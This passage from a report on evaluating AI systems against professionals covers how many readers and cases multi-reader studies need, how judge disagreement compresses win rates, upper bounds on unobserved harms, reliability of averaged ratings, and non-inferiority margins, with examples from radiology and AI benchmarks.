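Radiology researchers account for variation in both cases and people by using a *multi-reader, multi-case study*, in which several radiologists read the same set of scans using each of two methods. *G4 & the balanced metric family* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for testing new technology, and that a separate panel of experts commonly sets the reference standard. The radiologists who read the scans are producers in this report's terms, but the reasoning also applies to judges, because drawing conclusions about a profession requires sampling enough of its members.

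Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculated how large a new study would need to be to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Radiologists | Patients needed |
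|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

Three radiologists are too few to compare two kinds of scan, because one may do better with the first kind and another with the second. Adding patients makes the measurement of each radiologist more precise, but it doesn't show how other radiologists would do.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusions to the readers in the study. Limiting them this way also reduces the number of cases needed, from 213 patients to 126 with five radiologists.

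### What 71% agreement implies

Disagreement between judges also pulls scores towards the middle, and a simple model shows how far. Suppose that one piece of work in every pair is really better, and that each judge picks the wrong one with probability e. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

GDPval's agreement of 71% gives an e of 0.176, or about 18%. A model whose work was never better would still win 18% of its comparisons through judges' mistakes, and a model whose work was always better would win only 82%. Between those extremes,

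observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

so a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about 6.5.

This model assumes that every pair has one right answer, that judges never declare a tie, and that they err independently and at the same rate on every pair. At least two of these assumptions fail in GDPval. Its judges could declare ties, and GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, below the supposed minimum of 18%. The judges probably made fewer mistakes when an AI model's work was plainly worse.

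The most dangerous assumption is that errors are independent, because judges can share a mistake. If every judge prefers the longer reply, they will agree perfectly and the estimate of e will be zero, even when the longer replies are worse. Language models may be especially prone to this when they act as judges. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and language models labelled whether scientific questions had been answered. Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with a person. Agreement alone can't show whether the models applied the instructions more consistently or shared the same blind spots.

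The human raters in that study agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The kappa between a non-expert and a professional team was 0.17, apparently because the instructions didn't specify how sceptical to be before calling a question "substantially resolved". Adding more raters would not have fixed that, but clearer instructions might have.

The calculation of e doesn't work when experts hold different but defensible views. Suppose that 82% of housing lawyers would advise a certain tenant to negotiate and 18% would advise suing, all for good reasons. Two lawyers picked at random would agree about 70% of the time, roughly as often as GDPval's judges, even though neither had made a mistake. Adjusting the result to 100% for negotiation would erase a real division of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn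 and colleagues, 2024) treats the truth in such cases as a spread of answers instead of a single one.

Researchers can partly separate mistakes from differences of opinion by giving judges some cases a second time, after they have had time to forget their first verdicts. A judge who reverses a verdict was probably unsure or careless, while one who repeats it probably holds a settled view.

### Harms too rare to appear

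A study can also miss a harm because the harm is rare. If a harm occurs in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 cases without harm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use 3/n as a shortcut for the upper limit of the 95% interval after n cases without an event.

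AMIE's 100 supervised chats can establish only this limit, and it covers only harms that a supervisor would notice. If supervisors spotted half of the dangerous chats, the limit would rise to about 6%.

Ruling out an event rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no events. Grading them all at 109 minutes each, GDPval's figure for a first grading, would take one judge about 5,450 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

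Choosing cases in which a serious mistake is possible saves much of this effort. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 cases, half of them cancers. At the rate in the Swedish screening trial, 500 unselected women would have included about four cancers. A sample with this many cancers can show how often radiologists miss one, but to estimate how many women this would affect, researchers also need to know how common cancer is in the clinic.

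### A difference smaller than the judges' disagreement

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how disagreement between judges affects a small comparison, though it compared AI systems with each other rather than with people. The researchers asked six language models to plan an analysis of gene activity that could predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. In some runs, the model could use a package of research instructions and tools from AIPOCH, the company where the researchers work. Two blinded experts scored the 21 outputs from 1 to 7.

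Outputs produced with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.90. The two experts' scores for the same output differed by an average of 0.67.

A difference smaller than the judges' disagreement can still be real, because averaging over many cases cancels much of the noise, as it did in the Nairobi study. If the true difference is 0.39 and scores vary as much as they did here, about 30 outputs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but Yao and colleagues had 12 of one and 9 of the other.

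The study has other problems that more outputs would not solve. The intraclass correlation between the experts was −0.15, so an output that one expert liked was no more likely to please the other. The outputs may have been so similar in quality that the differences in ratings were mostly noise, or the experts may have valued different things. All 21 outputs also came from one task, so the study has a sample of one for judging whether the package helps with medical research in general. Yao and colleagues call the result exploratory and recommend larger studies.

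### Ways of combining judges

Averaging several judges' scores makes the result more stable. If r is the correlation between two judges' scores, the reliability of an average of k judges is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, applies this to earlier ratings of how creative people's drawings were. One rater's scores had a reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight raters' scores had a reliability of 0.84. The benchmark's developers estimated how much raters would agree from a pilot with 30 drawings, then chose 12 ratings per drawing. The meningitis judges agreed much less, with r at 0.18. At that level, the average of eight judges has a reliability of about 0.64, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 judges.

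Averaging doesn't undo the pull towards the middle. If every judge errs 18% of the time, a model that deserves to win every comparison will average 82% no matter how many judges vote. Taking a majority vote on each case does help if there is a right answer and the judges err independently. With three judges, the majority would then be wrong about 8% of the time, and with five, about 4%. But when good experts disagree, a majority vote hides the minority's view, as it did in MYCIN's 1976 study.

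Discussion among judges can correct a simple slip, such as overlooking a line in the notes. But it also lets a senior or confident judge sway the others, so the agreed verdict no longer reflects several independent opinions. Researchers can allow discussion and still have independent opinions if they record each judge's verdict before it starts.

Publishing the votes for each case takes almost no effort and shows differences that are lost in an average. Suppose eight judges rate two systems on eight cases, and both systems receive 62.5% approval. One system might get five of the eight votes on every case, while the other gets all eight votes on five cases and none on the other three. Users of the second system need to know which three cases it failed, whereas the judges were split over the first system's work on every case.

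Once a study has enough judges to represent the profession, a new case usually adds more information than another judge if the study only needs an average acceptability rating. Killip and colleagues favour more groups over more people in each group, which here means more cases. Homan and colleagues, by contrast, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few, and that as many as 100 could be the best use of a fixed budget. They were measuring how closely AI models match people's ratings of each item, such as how toxic a comment is, and a few people can't establish the typical rating of a divisive comment.

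### Showing that an AI system is no worse

In the MRI data that Hillis and Schartz used, one kind of scan was ahead by 0.044, but the difference was not significant because its confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088. The result is compatible with both no difference and a difference large enough to matter to patients.

A non-inferiority test, like the one in the Swedish screening trial, compares the confidence interval with a preset margin, the largest shortfall the researchers will accept. Suppose the margin is 5 points and an AI system's acceptability rating is 1 point below the doctors'. An interval from 8 points below to 6 above is inconclusive, while one from 4 below to 2 above establishes non-inferiority. If the AI system's rating were lower and the interval ran from 4 below to 1 below, the system would be worse than the doctors but still non-inferior, because the shortfall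 would be within the margin.

Small margins require many cases. If experts would accept 80% of each producer's work, a comparison needs about 250 cases per producer to have an 80% chance of establishing non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points, and about 1,000 with a margin of 5. With 100 cases per producer, the margin would have to be about 16 points. These figures assume one independent verdict per case and different cases for each producer. Using the same cases for both usually reduces the number needed.

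Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick one that the results meet. The right margin depends on how much harm a failure would do. A shortfall of 5 points might be acceptable for hotel booking manuals but not for advice about chest pain.

Judging errors make a real difference look smaller, which makes it harder to detect and makes non-inferiority easier to establish. If an AI system is 10 points worse and the judges err 18% of the time, the gap will look like about 6.5 points, and a large study with a margin of 8 points could find the system non-inferior. A non-inferiority result is therefore convincing only if the panel has shown that it can recognise poor work, as the meningitis judges did with the medical student's work.
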